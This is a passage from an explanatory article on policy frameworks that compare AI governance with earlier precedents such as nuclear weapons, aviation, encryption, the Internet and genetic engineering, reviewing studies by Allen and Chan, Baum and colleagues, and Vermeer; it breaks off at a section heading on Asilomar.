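# Published frameworks that compare AI with several governance precedents at once

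## What it means to compare AI with several precedents at once

AI governance means deciding who may build and use artificial intelligence, under what rules, and who checks that they are followed. Governments have little experience with AI, so people who propose rules for it usually reason from something older, such as nuclear power, the Internet or gene editing. Vermeer (2024) opens *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation, with the question "What is AI like?" and observes that people were already using their answers to justify particular ways of governing AI.

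An analogy for AI is a claim that AI resembles something else in ways that matter for how to govern it. Since 2017 researchers have also published studies, called frameworks, that compare AI with several older cases at once, using a stated set of questions or categories. Some frameworks cover four or five cases and others cover dozens, and their conclusions differ on what AI's regulators should imitate.

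### Three answers from 2023

Over seven months in 2023, three groups looked at much the same technology and asked for three incompatible policies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The letter argued that this was possible because society had already "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies. A footnote listed human cloning, changes to the human germline (DNA that passes to a person's descendants), gain-of-function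 research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) and eugenics.

Two months later Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies whose risks were too grave for society to wait and react. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Below the threshold they wanted no licences or audits, because the risks of existing models seemed to them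 on a par with those of other Internet technologies. So they used two analogies, a nuclear one for future systems and an Internet one for the systems they were selling. They also rejected stopping development, which they thought would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

The third answer came on 31 October in the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. More than 1,800 people signed it, asking for "openness, transparency, and broad access". They granted that people can abuse openly available models, but replied that people abuse proprietary technologies too, and that public access and scrutiny had made technology safer "time and time again". They also cited history to warn that hasty regulation of the wrong kind concentrates power. The statement names no particular technology, though Vermeer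 associates it with the norms of open sharing that shaped the Internet.

These policies conflict. An inspectorate with power over the deployment of the strongest models would sooner or later forbid someone to publish one, which Mozilla's signatories wanted people to be free to do. The historical support in each text is also thin, consisting of a footnote with four entries in one, a sentence on nuclear energy and synthetic biology in another, and an unspecific appeal to experience in the third. One of the footnote's examples is ambiguous evidence for a pause. Scientists called for a moratorium on editing the human germline, but in 2018, as Vermeer recounts, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies with edited genomes, and later went to prison for it. This could count as a pause that failed or one that mostly held. The difference matters to anyone who wants to pause AI, but a bare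 list of examples doesn't help readers decide.

Even so, two of the three ideas have kept coming back. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. In July of that year China became the first major power to propose a dedicated international institution for AI, according to a post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The post also argues for such a body, using the example of the IAEA. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that by October 2026 the leaders of four laboratories that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) had responded to a call to slow development. People are still choosing policies by analogy, so it seems worth asking how to do it well.

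### Why one analogy is not enough

Analogies influence policy partly through what they leave out. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of the metaphors people use for AI, notes that a new technology can always be compared to several things, and that settling on one analogy tends to hide the others. The chosen analogy may also miss an important trait of the technology or suggest one that it lacks. The review cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, though a smaller majority of them still favoured law and order.

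Even a carefully worded comparison with a single precedent has a further problem, because any one case combines several features. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, cost a great deal to develop, and need special materials that inspectors can look for. An international agency inspects nuclear sites. Someone who studies only the nuclear case cannot tell which of the weapons' features made inspection possible, and so cannot tell whether AI, which shares some of them, could be inspected too.

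Adding a second case can show which features of a precedent don't always occur together. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons with the Biological Weapons Convention. (A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or harmful uses.) Biological weapons also endanger whole populations, yet their convention has no formal inspection process and relies on what states choose to report. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while the convention was in force, until defectors exposed the work. Danger alone therefore does not guarantee inspections, and a proposal modelled on the IAEA needs some other reason to expect them. Including the convention also gives the paper evidence of what can happen without inspections, which it would largely lack if it covered only agreements that have them.

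A little quantitative evidence also suggests that older cases are informative about AI. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test for software that automates policy analysis, includes a task in which the software must name the mechanism behind a governance failure. Adding historical examples from outside AI raised accuracy on held-out test cases from 75% to 83%. This is a modest gain on a narrow task, and it is more relevant to explaining failures than to preventing them.

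Adding more precedents does not create a controlled experiment, however. If a framework uses four yes-or-no features, sixteen combinations are possible, and four precedents can cover at most four of them. AI may well have a combination that none of them covers. In that case, no precedent would match AI on all four features, and a regulator would have to borrow parts of precedents rather than adopt one whole.

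### A small invented example

A researcher who wants advice on governing AI might pick two older cases, commercial explosives and amateur radio. Each is a precedent, meaning an earlier technology, treaty, institution or regulated industry whose governance she compares with that of AI. For each precedent, she asks how much harm one misuse can do and how easily an outsider can detect illicit use. These features are her dimensions, and the value she gives each precedent on each dimension is a rating.

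| | Harm from one misuse | Ease of detecting illicit use |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial explosives | High | Low |
| Amateur radio | Low | High |
| AI, if she has in mind models in large data centres | High | High |
| AI, if she has in mind open-weight models on private computers | High | Low |

Her verdict is her conclusion about which precedent, or which part of one, suits AI. If she is thinking of models in large data centres, AI resembles explosives in the harm it can do and radio in how easily it can be detected, since a big data centre is hard to hide. She might then recommend licences for buyers, as for explosives, and monitoring stations, as for radio. If she is thinking of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, AI has the same ratings as explosives in both columns, and the comparison with radio adds nothing. The history of explosives and radio is the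 same in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because she means different things by AI.

The example also shows how crude ratings can be. The "high" harm rating given to a stolen box of quarry charges would also apply to an engineered pandemic, even though the harm could differ by a factor of a million.

### Technologies, treaties, institutions, industries and descriptions

Frameworks differ in the kind of thing they compare. The word "nuclear" shows how much this matters, because it appears in comparisons of every kind.

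Some researchers, including Allen and Chan in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) and Vermeer, compare AI with other technologies. They treat the nuclear precedent as a body of knowledge and equipment, which naturally raises the questions of what it costs to enter the field and who can be kept out. Wasil and colleagues study treaties and similar agreements, and their nuclear cases include the START treaties that limited American and Russian arsenals. Comparing agreements raises the questions of what the parties promised and what happened when someone broke the promise.

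Other studies compare institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) and the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* both treat the IAEA as an organisation whose functions an AI body might copy. Others compare regulated industries. In *When code isn’t law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025), "nuclear" means power stations overseen by an expert agency, much as aviation is. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) draws on nine auditing regimes from high-risk industries to consider whether governments or private firms should examine AI models.

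The last kind consists of ways of describing AI, and the review of metaphors is the main example. It examines what such descriptions bring to a policymaker's mind. Calling AI a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, for example, brings to mind races between states and the spread of weapons.

So two authors may both say they compare AI with the nuclear case and yet share hardly any evidence. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) finds this variety across 43 works and argues that a precedent can be useful without closely resembling AI. The kinds of precedent sometimes overlap. Wasil and colleagues count the IAEA among their security agreements, while Ho and colleagues count it among their institutions. But a lesson about one kind does not necessarily hold for another. For example, a treaty may survive a violation even if the activity it regulates is hard to monitor.

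### Five questions to ask of a framework

The same five questions can be put to all of these studies, whatever they compare.

1. What did the researchers compare, and why those cases? Fame is a common reason, and Vermeer chose four technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to borrow from their governance. That is a sensible way to check live proposals. It is a poor way to find a precedent nobody has thought of.

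2. On which dimensions did they compare them? Some dimensions describe the thing to be governed, such as the cost of entry. Others describe the arrangement that governs it, such as who sits on the board. Only dimensions of the former sort can reveal whether AI is similar to the precedent, and a framework without any may still be a good guide to designing an agreement.

3. Who gave the ratings, and how? One author may have read the histories and made a judgement, or several people may have rated separately and compared notes. If a framework gives no method, a reader cannot know whether a second rater would have filled in the table the same way.

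4. Did they rate AI itself? As the toy example suggests, this can matter more than anything in the precedents' rows. Where AI has no rating, readers have to supply their own, and they will tend to supply the one that suits the policy they already favour.

5. What verdict followed? It may name one precedent, or take parts from several, or set conditions under which each would apply. It is worth checking whether the ratings support it, since an author can reach a reasonable verdict that owes almost nothing to the comparison.

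### The main frameworks by date

- 2017: Allen and Chan for the Belfer Center, on military technologies
- July 2023: Ho and colleagues, on international institutions
- September 2023: the Institute for Law & AI's survey of international institutions
- 2023: the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors for AI
- July 2024: *Public vs Private Bodies*, on auditing in high-risk industries
- August 2024: Vermeer, on technologies since the Second World War
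- September 2024: Wasil and colleagues, on security agreements
- 2025: Judge and colleagues, on regulated industries
- August 2025: Hatz, on research that draws on the nuclear precedent

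## Allen and Chan's 2017 comparison with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the oldest of these frameworks at the request of Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Harvard's Belfer Center published the study in July 2017, a month after Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

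Allen and Chan wanted to know what the US government should do about AI, so they studied how it had handled earlier technologies that changed warfare. They chose nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology because each had led to large changes in the strategy, organisation, priorities and budgets of the national security agencies. They argued that AI would matter at least as much. They concentrated on the early decades of each technology because officials then had to set policy without knowing what the technology would become, much as they did with AI in 2017.

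Allen and Chan's choice of cases is a sensible way to find useful stories, but it assumes that AI will be transformative, since all four technologies turned out to be. Including some military technologies that were expected to be revolutionary but weren't would have made the comparison a better guide to how much a government should commit early on. The comparison can help readers understand how to manage a transformative technology, but the claim that AI is one rests on Allen and Chan's separate argument about what AI can do.

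### The five dimensions

Allen and Chan profiled each technology on five dimensions: its destructive potential, its cost, its complexity, the overlap between its civilian and military uses, and the difficulty of spying on or monitoring its development. Overlapping uses make monitoring harder, since it is difficult to tell a weapons programme from a business if both buy the same equipment.

The history of the four technologies shows why these features matter. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city. But the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, most of it spent on producing uranium and plutonium in enormous factories.

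Aircraft became much more expensive as they developed. The Wright brothers spent around $1,000 on the work that led to their first powered flight, while a modern combat aircraft costs tens of millions of dollars and needs an industry to support it. Civil and military aviation share engines, materials and engineers. Even so, an air force's aircraft are fairly easy to count because they need runways and stand on them.

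Cyber weapons are nearly the opposite of nuclear weapons. They can be cheap, a small team can write them, and the work looks like any other office work. But they have mostly damaged data and computer systems, though they have occasionally caused physical damage, as when the Stuxnet program broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

Before 2017, biotechnology already combined great potential for harm with falling costs and poor visibility. A contagious pathogen could kill on the scale of a nuclear war, the laboratories that might make one resemble those that make vaccines, and making one takes less money and skill than it used to.

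Allen and Chan then rated AI on the same five dimensions:

| Dimension | AI's rating in 2017 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | AI will at least strengthen autonomous weapons and espionage; systems that surpass people might threaten humanity's existence |
| Cost | Varied, potentially low | Leading research is expensive, but others can use the results cheaply |
| Complexity | Varied, potentially low | Breakthroughs need rare experts, while applying known methods takes less skill |
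| Civil and military overlap | High | Companies and armed forces want the same people and similar hardware |
| Difficulty of espionage and monitoring | High | Hostile work is hard to distinguish from commercial work and leaves few physical markers |

Allen and Chan concluded that AI could be a "worst-case scenario". Nuclear weapons are extremely destructive but expensive and fairly conspicuous, while cyber weapons are cheap and hidden but usually do limited harm. AI might rate badly on every measure, being as destructive as nuclear weapons but also cheap, hidden and easy for anyone with a laptop to copy.

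The word "might" matters because the ratings don't all describe the same AI. The rating for the gravest harm is based on a hypothetical system more capable than people, while the ratings for low cost and complexity are based largely on ordinary software that uses methods others have already worked out. A cheap program that sorts satellite images and an enormously expensive system that could overpower a state are both AI, but neither has the worst rating on all five dimensions. The worst case also requires the dangerous system itself to become cheap.

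Once a developer has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing, and a new owner needs no equivalent of enriched uranium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes this contrast with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply after someone releases their weights or the know-how reaches open communities. Allen and Chan's 2017 ratings are therefore best read as a warning about what happens after a model is released or stolen. Before then, leading models are expensive and few developers make them, so policy can target those developers.

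The nuclear record suggests that theft deserves as much attention as deliberate release. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, would not keep an AI project's key ideas from rivals for long. After stealing bomb designs, the Soviet Union still needed years to produce plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

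### How well the United States managed its earlier technologies

In a second table, Allen and Chan grade the US government's management of each precedent against three goals: preserving US technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. They recommend the same goals for AI.

Allen and Chan rate aerospace highest, as a success on every goal. The United States built the leading aircraft industry, civil aviation became an ordinary part of life, and flying became very safe. They rate nuclear technology and cyber as partial failures on catastrophic risk.

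No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands and came close to disaster more than once. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated. In cyber, one of the failures came only weeks before the study was published. Hackers had stolen and published tools from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used one to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

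WannaCry also shows that the three goals can work against one another. The agency had developed the tool to keep an American advantage, but once stolen, the tool became a danger to everybody. If a table grades leadership and risk in separate cells, a reader may not notice that success in one helped cause failure in the other. This conflict is surely relevant to AI, where a government may want its own companies to build the strongest models quickly and also want nobody to have a dangerous model.

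It also seems odd to credit the United States with success at mitigating catastrophic risk from aerospace, since its aircraft burned Tokyo in March 1945, killing around 100,000 people in one night, and later dropped the first atomic bombs. The grade is reasonable if it covers only accidents or harm to Americans, but it would be hard to defend from the point of view of the people who were bombed. Allen and Chan were advising one government, so the narrower standard is legitimate, but it means that aerospace is a model of success for AI only from the point of view of the United States.

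Luck also affects outcomes, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the policy was good. The bombs in North Carolina could have turned a partial failure into a total one without any change in how the government managed its arsenal. Four cases from one government are too few to separate luck from policy, so the grades are only informed judgements about history.

### From the cases to five lessons

Later writers have borrowed the study's lessons more readily than any other part of it, and the four cases support some of those lessons better than others.

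Allen and Chan's first conclusion was that radical technological change leads to radical policy ideas. They expected governments to consider measures on AI as extraordinary as those of the early nuclear age, and to enact some of them. The nuclear case fits this conclusion well. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for fission and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and according to Hatz, scholars cite both the seriousness of the offer and its failure. The lesson is about what governments will discuss, not necessarily what they will adopt.

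Their second lesson, that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but that governments can manage them, depends heavily on the 1899 ban on aerial bombing.

The third lesson is that government must both promote and restrain commerce. Their example is the Rolls-Royce Nene, a jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it, and a derivative powered the MiG-15 fighters that American and British pilots faced in Korea. The case is simpler than that of AI because an official could have refused to export a physical engine, while much of AI research circulates as published papers and code.

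The study's fourth lesson is that governments must set formal safety goals and fund them. In each case officials had to trade safety against performance, and they responded better to some risks than to others. Across all four, safety improved when the government created an organisation formally tasked with improving it and gave it money, talented staff, and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights. This is probably the study's most useful finding, because it concerns how governments behave and does not require AI to resemble a bomb or an aircraft. Governments often create safety bodies after a bad accident, when engineers are also learning fast and safety would probably have improved anyway, but the pattern holds across four quite different technologies, unlike the arms-race lesson.

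The fifth is that the national interest changes with the technology. The United States developed biological weapons aggressively, then gave them up as they became cheaper and simpler. Restraint came to suit American interests because weapons that poor states and small groups can afford take away a rich state's advantage. Allen and Chan added that a government can sometimes change a technology's profile on purpose. Investment in stealth aircraft, for instance, shifted the balance between attack and defence and gave the United States a lasting edge.

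That last lesson could support a stronger conclusion about AI than the study draws. If falling cost and complexity made restraint attractive for biological weapons, and AI's cost and complexity are potentially low, the United States may have a similar interest in limiting some military AI. By Allen and Chan's account, a leading power gains from arms control when weaker actors can acquire powerful weapons cheaply. They expected AI to give weak states and non-state groups capabilities that only strong states had, such as a form of long-range precision strike using commercial delivery drones. They also thought hacking campaigns that then needed many skilled people might become automated and easily available on the black market.

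### What the 1899 ban can prove

Allen and Chan argue that preventing the expanded military use of AI is likely impossible because AI will be as irresistible to armed forces as aircraft were. Fear of bombing from the air led states to agree to a ban in 1899, but they quickly abandoned voluntary restraint and fought in the air during the First World War. Allen and Chan therefore consider outright bans on AI in national security unrealistic and say governments should aim for the more modest goal of safe and effective management.

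At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states agreed for five years not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Powered aeroplanes did not yet exist; the Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. The time limit left states free to take up bombing later if it became useful. The American delegate William Crozier had argued for the limit on the grounds that balloons were then too inaccurate to be anything but indiscriminate, but that better machines might one day strike precisely and shorten wars.

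The ban expired on schedule. A second conference renewed it in 1907, to last until a third conference met, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign. The third conference never took place. The renewed ban applied only between states that had accepted it, and ceased to apply if a state that had not accepted it joined the war. No ban therefore bound all the great powers when they went to war in 1914.

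The case is therefore a weak test of whether states can hold back an attractive weapon. The 1899 signatories had no inspectors or penalties, and the weapon they agreed to give up barely worked. When it started to work, several of the most important states declined to give it up. This supports the narrower claim that a ban agreed while a weapon is useless may not last once the weapon becomes useful, which should worry advocates of early AI treaties. But the case cannot show that a permanent ban with wide membership would have failed, because nobody tried one.

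There are also counterexamples, including biological weapons, which fall under one of the study's own cases. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and joined the convention that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union violated the convention, but most states did not build biological arsenals. In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely, and that ban has mostly held. Neither blinding lasers nor biological weapons would have been as militarily useful as aircraft, which probably explains the difference.

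This points to a better argument for Allen and Chan's conclusion. A ban covering logistics, intelligence analysis, translation, targeting and cyber defence would be unattractive because AI is useful for all of them, and hard to check because much of it is the same software that businesses use. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though it could include a race in military applications. On this view, the pessimism is well founded for military AI in general but much less so for particular uses, such as a system that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons. Allen and Chan allow for this distinction by recommending that the State Department and the National Security Council study which applications the United States should seek to restrict by treaty.

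### Eleven recommendations

Allen and Chan's recommendations follow the three goals. To preserve leadership, the Defense Department should run war games on AI, fund long-term strategic analysis, and put research money where it would bring a lasting advantage. It should also join the intelligence agencies in investing heavily in ways to counter an opponent's AI. To support peaceful use, the government should fund more basic research, formally consult industry on AI with both civilian and military uses, and give more resources to In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies on behalf of the intelligence agencies. To address catastrophic risk, besides the study of treaties, they proposed dedicated AI safety organisations in the military and intelligence services, research on fail-safe systems, and technical defences against AI-made forgeries.

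Some of these recommendations come directly from the historical cases. The one for safety organisations, for example, applies the fourth lesson. Others, such as the work on forgeries, come from the study's separate analysis of what AI could do and don't depend on the history.

Allen and Chan noted that most advances were happening in companies and universities, that private funding was far larger than the government's, and that government must restrain commercial activity as well as promote it. Surprisingly, their list includes several ways to promote that activity but no direct restraint on companies that build AI. All the safety work would happen inside government or under its research contracts. The list also leaves out the radical measures of the first lesson. These omissions may reflect what an intelligence official could act on in 2017, when AI companies had not yet built anything that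 most people would have thought of licensing.

### What has aged since 2017

The claim that AI development leaves few physical markers has held up worst. It was reasonable when a modest number of processors could produce a notable result. Developers now train the most capable models on huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a town, and the buildings appear in satellite images and planning applications. In her 2025 review, Hatz describes a group of proposals that treat advanced chips much as nuclear policy treats fissile material, as a scarce input whose supply governments can control. One of these, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", is modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under it, states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict essential inputs to states that did not join.

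If AI has a bottleneck of this kind, it resembles a nuclear weapon more than a cyber weapon, at least while a developer is training a model. The worst-case rating on monitoring then no longer applies to every stage. Some critics in Hatz's review still object that AI is digital and hard to detect, and they have a point about the later stages. Inspectors can find a data centre, but they cannot easily tell from outside what someone is training in it, and they have little hope of finding every copy of a model that has already spread.

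The forecast that population would matter less for national power, giving small countries with an edge in AI influence far beyond their size, has also fared badly so far. The leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, more because of capital, chips and electricity than population, but large economies have plenty of those too. Allen and Chan's predictions about forged audio and video have held up much better. They expected forgeries to improve quickly, get cheaper and erode the trust many institutions rely on, and anyone with a phone can now make convincing fakes.

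Their five dimensions also omit whether the people who build a technology understand it, which now seems important. *Three Lenses* lists opacity among AI's risks, since modern systems can develop behaviour that their makers did not plan and cannot fully explain. An engineer in 1950 did not know everything about a hydrogen bomb, but had no reason to wonder about its goals. None of Allen and Chan's four precedents scores badly on this dimension, so including it would have made AI look less like all of them. Vermeer's study for RAND later used a partly different set of features, and its cases again included nuclear technology and genetic engineering.

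### The same question with asteroids and global warming

Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, used a different criterion from Allen and Chan to choose precedents. They picked risks severe enough to threaten the whole world: biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Baum first announced the chapter in December 2019, before chatbots made AI risk a popular subject.

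The chapter gives no table of ratings. Each case shares one main feature with AI, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where three of the four authors worked. Biotechnology is risky and has many beneficial uses. Nuclear weapons matter greatly to military powers, and the first race to build them shows what an AI race might be like. Global warming results partly from powerful corporations seeking profit. Asteroids could do harm of the highest severity, and people used to laugh at anyone who raised the subject.

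Two of Baum and colleagues' four cases overlap with Allen and Chan's, but the two papers use different history. Allen and Chan's account of biotechnology, which is useful to a defence official, is mainly about weapons and a state that decided it was better off without them. Baum and colleagues' account, which is useful to a laboratory director, covers arguments among scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed how to handle the new techniques for recombining DNA, and in the continuing dispute over gain-of-function research.

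The role of companies differs even more. In the 2017 study, they are a source of national strength that the government must support and occasionally restrain, and officials and AI laboratories have a tense relationship because they want different things. The global warming precedent suggests that companies can also become an obstacle. The fossil fuel industry tried to play down the danger of its own product, and Baum and colleagues warn that AI companies could do the same. The nuclear and aerospace cases don't naturally suggest this risk, because governments ran or paid for most of the early work. Private firms develop most AI, so the lack of any such case in the 2017 study is a real gap.

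Asteroids, which nobody builds or sells, are included as evidence that officials can learn to take a risk seriously despite what Baum and colleagues call its "giggle factor". Astronomers and films helped make the idea familiar, and in the 1990s the US Congress asked NASA to find most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth. The example is encouraging, but it was an unusually easy case because a telescope survey costs little and no industry loses money if it succeeds.

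Baum and colleagues drew four general lessons, the third of which shows why asteroids were easy:

- Extreme severity may not be enough to make people act.
- Incentives and cultural or intellectual leanings affect how people see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain.
- Success often depends on winning the support of those who stand to lose from the effort.
- Wider social and political conditions do much to shape both the risks and the response.

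The first of these seems to contradict the 2017 lessons. Allen and Chan expected revolutionary technology to bring extraordinary policies, while Baum and colleagues doubt that even a threat to the whole world will move people to act. Both can be right, since governments took the Baruch Plan seriously and still let it fail. But people who agree with Allen and Chan will prepare good plans for when governments want them, and those who agree with Baum and colleagues will spend more effort on the people who would block the plans. The lesson about potential losers is a place to start on that second task.

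This approach is imprecise. It includes each precedent for a single feature shared with AI, so it can't show which is closest to AI overall, or whether a lesson would still hold if a different feature counted for more. Its general lessons apply to most large public problems, from smoking to road safety, and don't tell a government what to inspect or whom to license. Allen and Chan's dimensions are specific enough for someone to notice when they are wrong, as they were about physical markers.

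On nuclear weapons, the two studies do take similar views of strategy. Hatz notes that Baum and colleagues suggest rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for an attack on its essential AI infrastructure. This is close to Allen and Chan's idea of a race that states cannot avoid but can manage. Baum and colleagues' suggestion also depends on infrastructure being large and valuable enough to be worth attacking, which is much truer of AI run in data centres than of the cheap, nearly invisible AI in Allen and Chan's 2017 ratings.

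Recent work still groups AI with planetary dangers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025) cover climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. They agree that all five call for better global governance. Allen and Chan had no reason to grade that goal, since they had an American client and three American goals.

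## RAND's 2024 comparison with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering

Vermeer's study, which RAND published in August 2024, covers only generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and compares it with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. In 2017, Allen and Chan had looked for technologies that transformed warfare. Vermeer instead started from policies that people were already proposing for AI and examined what happened when governments and scientists had tried something similar. He concludes that none of the four is a complete model for AI, but that each has lessons for a certain kind of AI.

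### Why these four

Vermeer says he chose these four technologies because influential people wanted to borrow from their governance and because they differ enough to offer different lessons. Nuclear technology corresponds to the 2023 proposals for an inspectorate, the Internet to those for openness, and genetic engineering to those for a pause.

Encryption fits the first reason less well, since Vermeer does not name anyone who hoped to govern AI the way the United States once governed encryption. He calls that history a cautionary tale. Including it improves the comparison, because regulators could learn little about when control fails from precedents in which every form of control had worked.

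Vermeer examines three themes in the four histories. The first is agreement on norms for what people should and shouldn't do with a technology. The second is the difference between physical and nonphysical assets. A government can count, guard or seize enriched uranium, but it can do little about an algorithm once other people know it. The third is partnership between public and private bodies, which Vermeer thinks is unavoidable for any important technology and more likely to go well if governments plan for it.

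He says he picked details of each history to illustrate these themes, so the histories explain the themes better than they test them. Testing whether shared norms matter more than, say, money or luck would require cases chosen without that idea in mind.

### Nuclear weapons spread less than Kennedy feared

In 1946 the US Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and barred it from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on the bomb with a test in 1949, though some US officials had expected it to last. By the 1960s many in Washington had become fatalistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

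States built up several layers of control over nuclear technology. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, from 1968. Other agreements restricted tests, trade in nuclear materials, and the missiles that carry warheads. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, though dozens could have, and South Africa dismantled its own. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that began sharing civilian nuclear technology in 1953, probably helped weapons to spread and also produced much of the system that later limited that spread.

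Vermeer attributes the success of nuclear governance mainly to control of physical things. Secrecy was necessary but unreliable, because leaks could not be undone and a determined state could repeat the research. He says the nuclear model has limited use for AI if AI has nothing comparable to fissile material.

### The United States gave the Internet away

The Internet began as a government project. The Defense Department's research agency paid for the early work on TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange data, and its designers published the details in 1974. Engineers settled technical questions through open memos called Requests for Comments, and still do. In the 1980s the U.S. National Science Foundation ran the main backbone network and pushed its regional networks to find commercial customers. It stopped funding the backbone in 1995 and left the infrastructure to private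 companies. Private groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical standards, took over most of the governance.

Vermeer thinks the Internet may show private-sector leadership at its best. The government paid for the risky early stage, was an important first customer, and then stepped back, giving up some power. When American officials asked the Internet Engineering Task Force to change its protocols to allow lawful interception of communications, the engineers refused because they thought it would weaken security and privacy.

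Vermeer also uses the Internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet see what harm it will do, and by the time they can, changing it is difficult. For example, a different design for the system that turns website names into numerical addresses might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments. Vermeer declines to say whether more state control would have been better overall, which seems right, because the government that might have foreseen censorship was also asking for easier interception.

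### How American controls on encryption collapsed

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was in practice a government activity. Then computers spread, companies acquired data worth protecting, and academics with NSF funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key.

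The National Security Agency (NSA) monitored foreign communications, and some of its staff were dismayed. They tried to persuade the NSF to stop funding cryptography research, and when that failed, they turned to the rules on arms exports. After the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was warned that one of its symposia would break those rules, the press portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. The agency then began to discuss the problem in public, which it had rarely done. From 1979 it worked with the NSF and the American Council on Education, and academics came to accept that some national security review of cryptography research was legitimate, within limits.

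That agreement broke down as commerce grew. For the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could sell strong encryption abroad only with an exemption, granted for instance if the product reserved a spare key for the authorities. Banks, shops and hospitals needed strong encryption to do business online, and companies felt shut out of the decisions. Software was also very hard to stop at a border. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, which soon spread abroad. In 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed text.

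A 1996 National Research Council report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and court cases over free speech weakened the controls further, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

Vermeer grants that the policy very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, probably the ones the NSA worried about most, got it anyway. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and the NSA lost a good deal of public trust. Engineers also wrote deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. These were still causing security holes in 2015 and 2023, and the 2023 ones were in a radio standard that emergency services use.

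Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. PGP's spread was arguably such a breach, but the weak encryption standards do not fit the definition well, because they came from companies obeying the rules. Stricter enforcement would have produced more of them. A government that wants to limit what AI companies can sell abroad has to watch for both kinds of failure, and only breaches show up as violations.

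### Asilomar in 1975 and the edited babies of 2018

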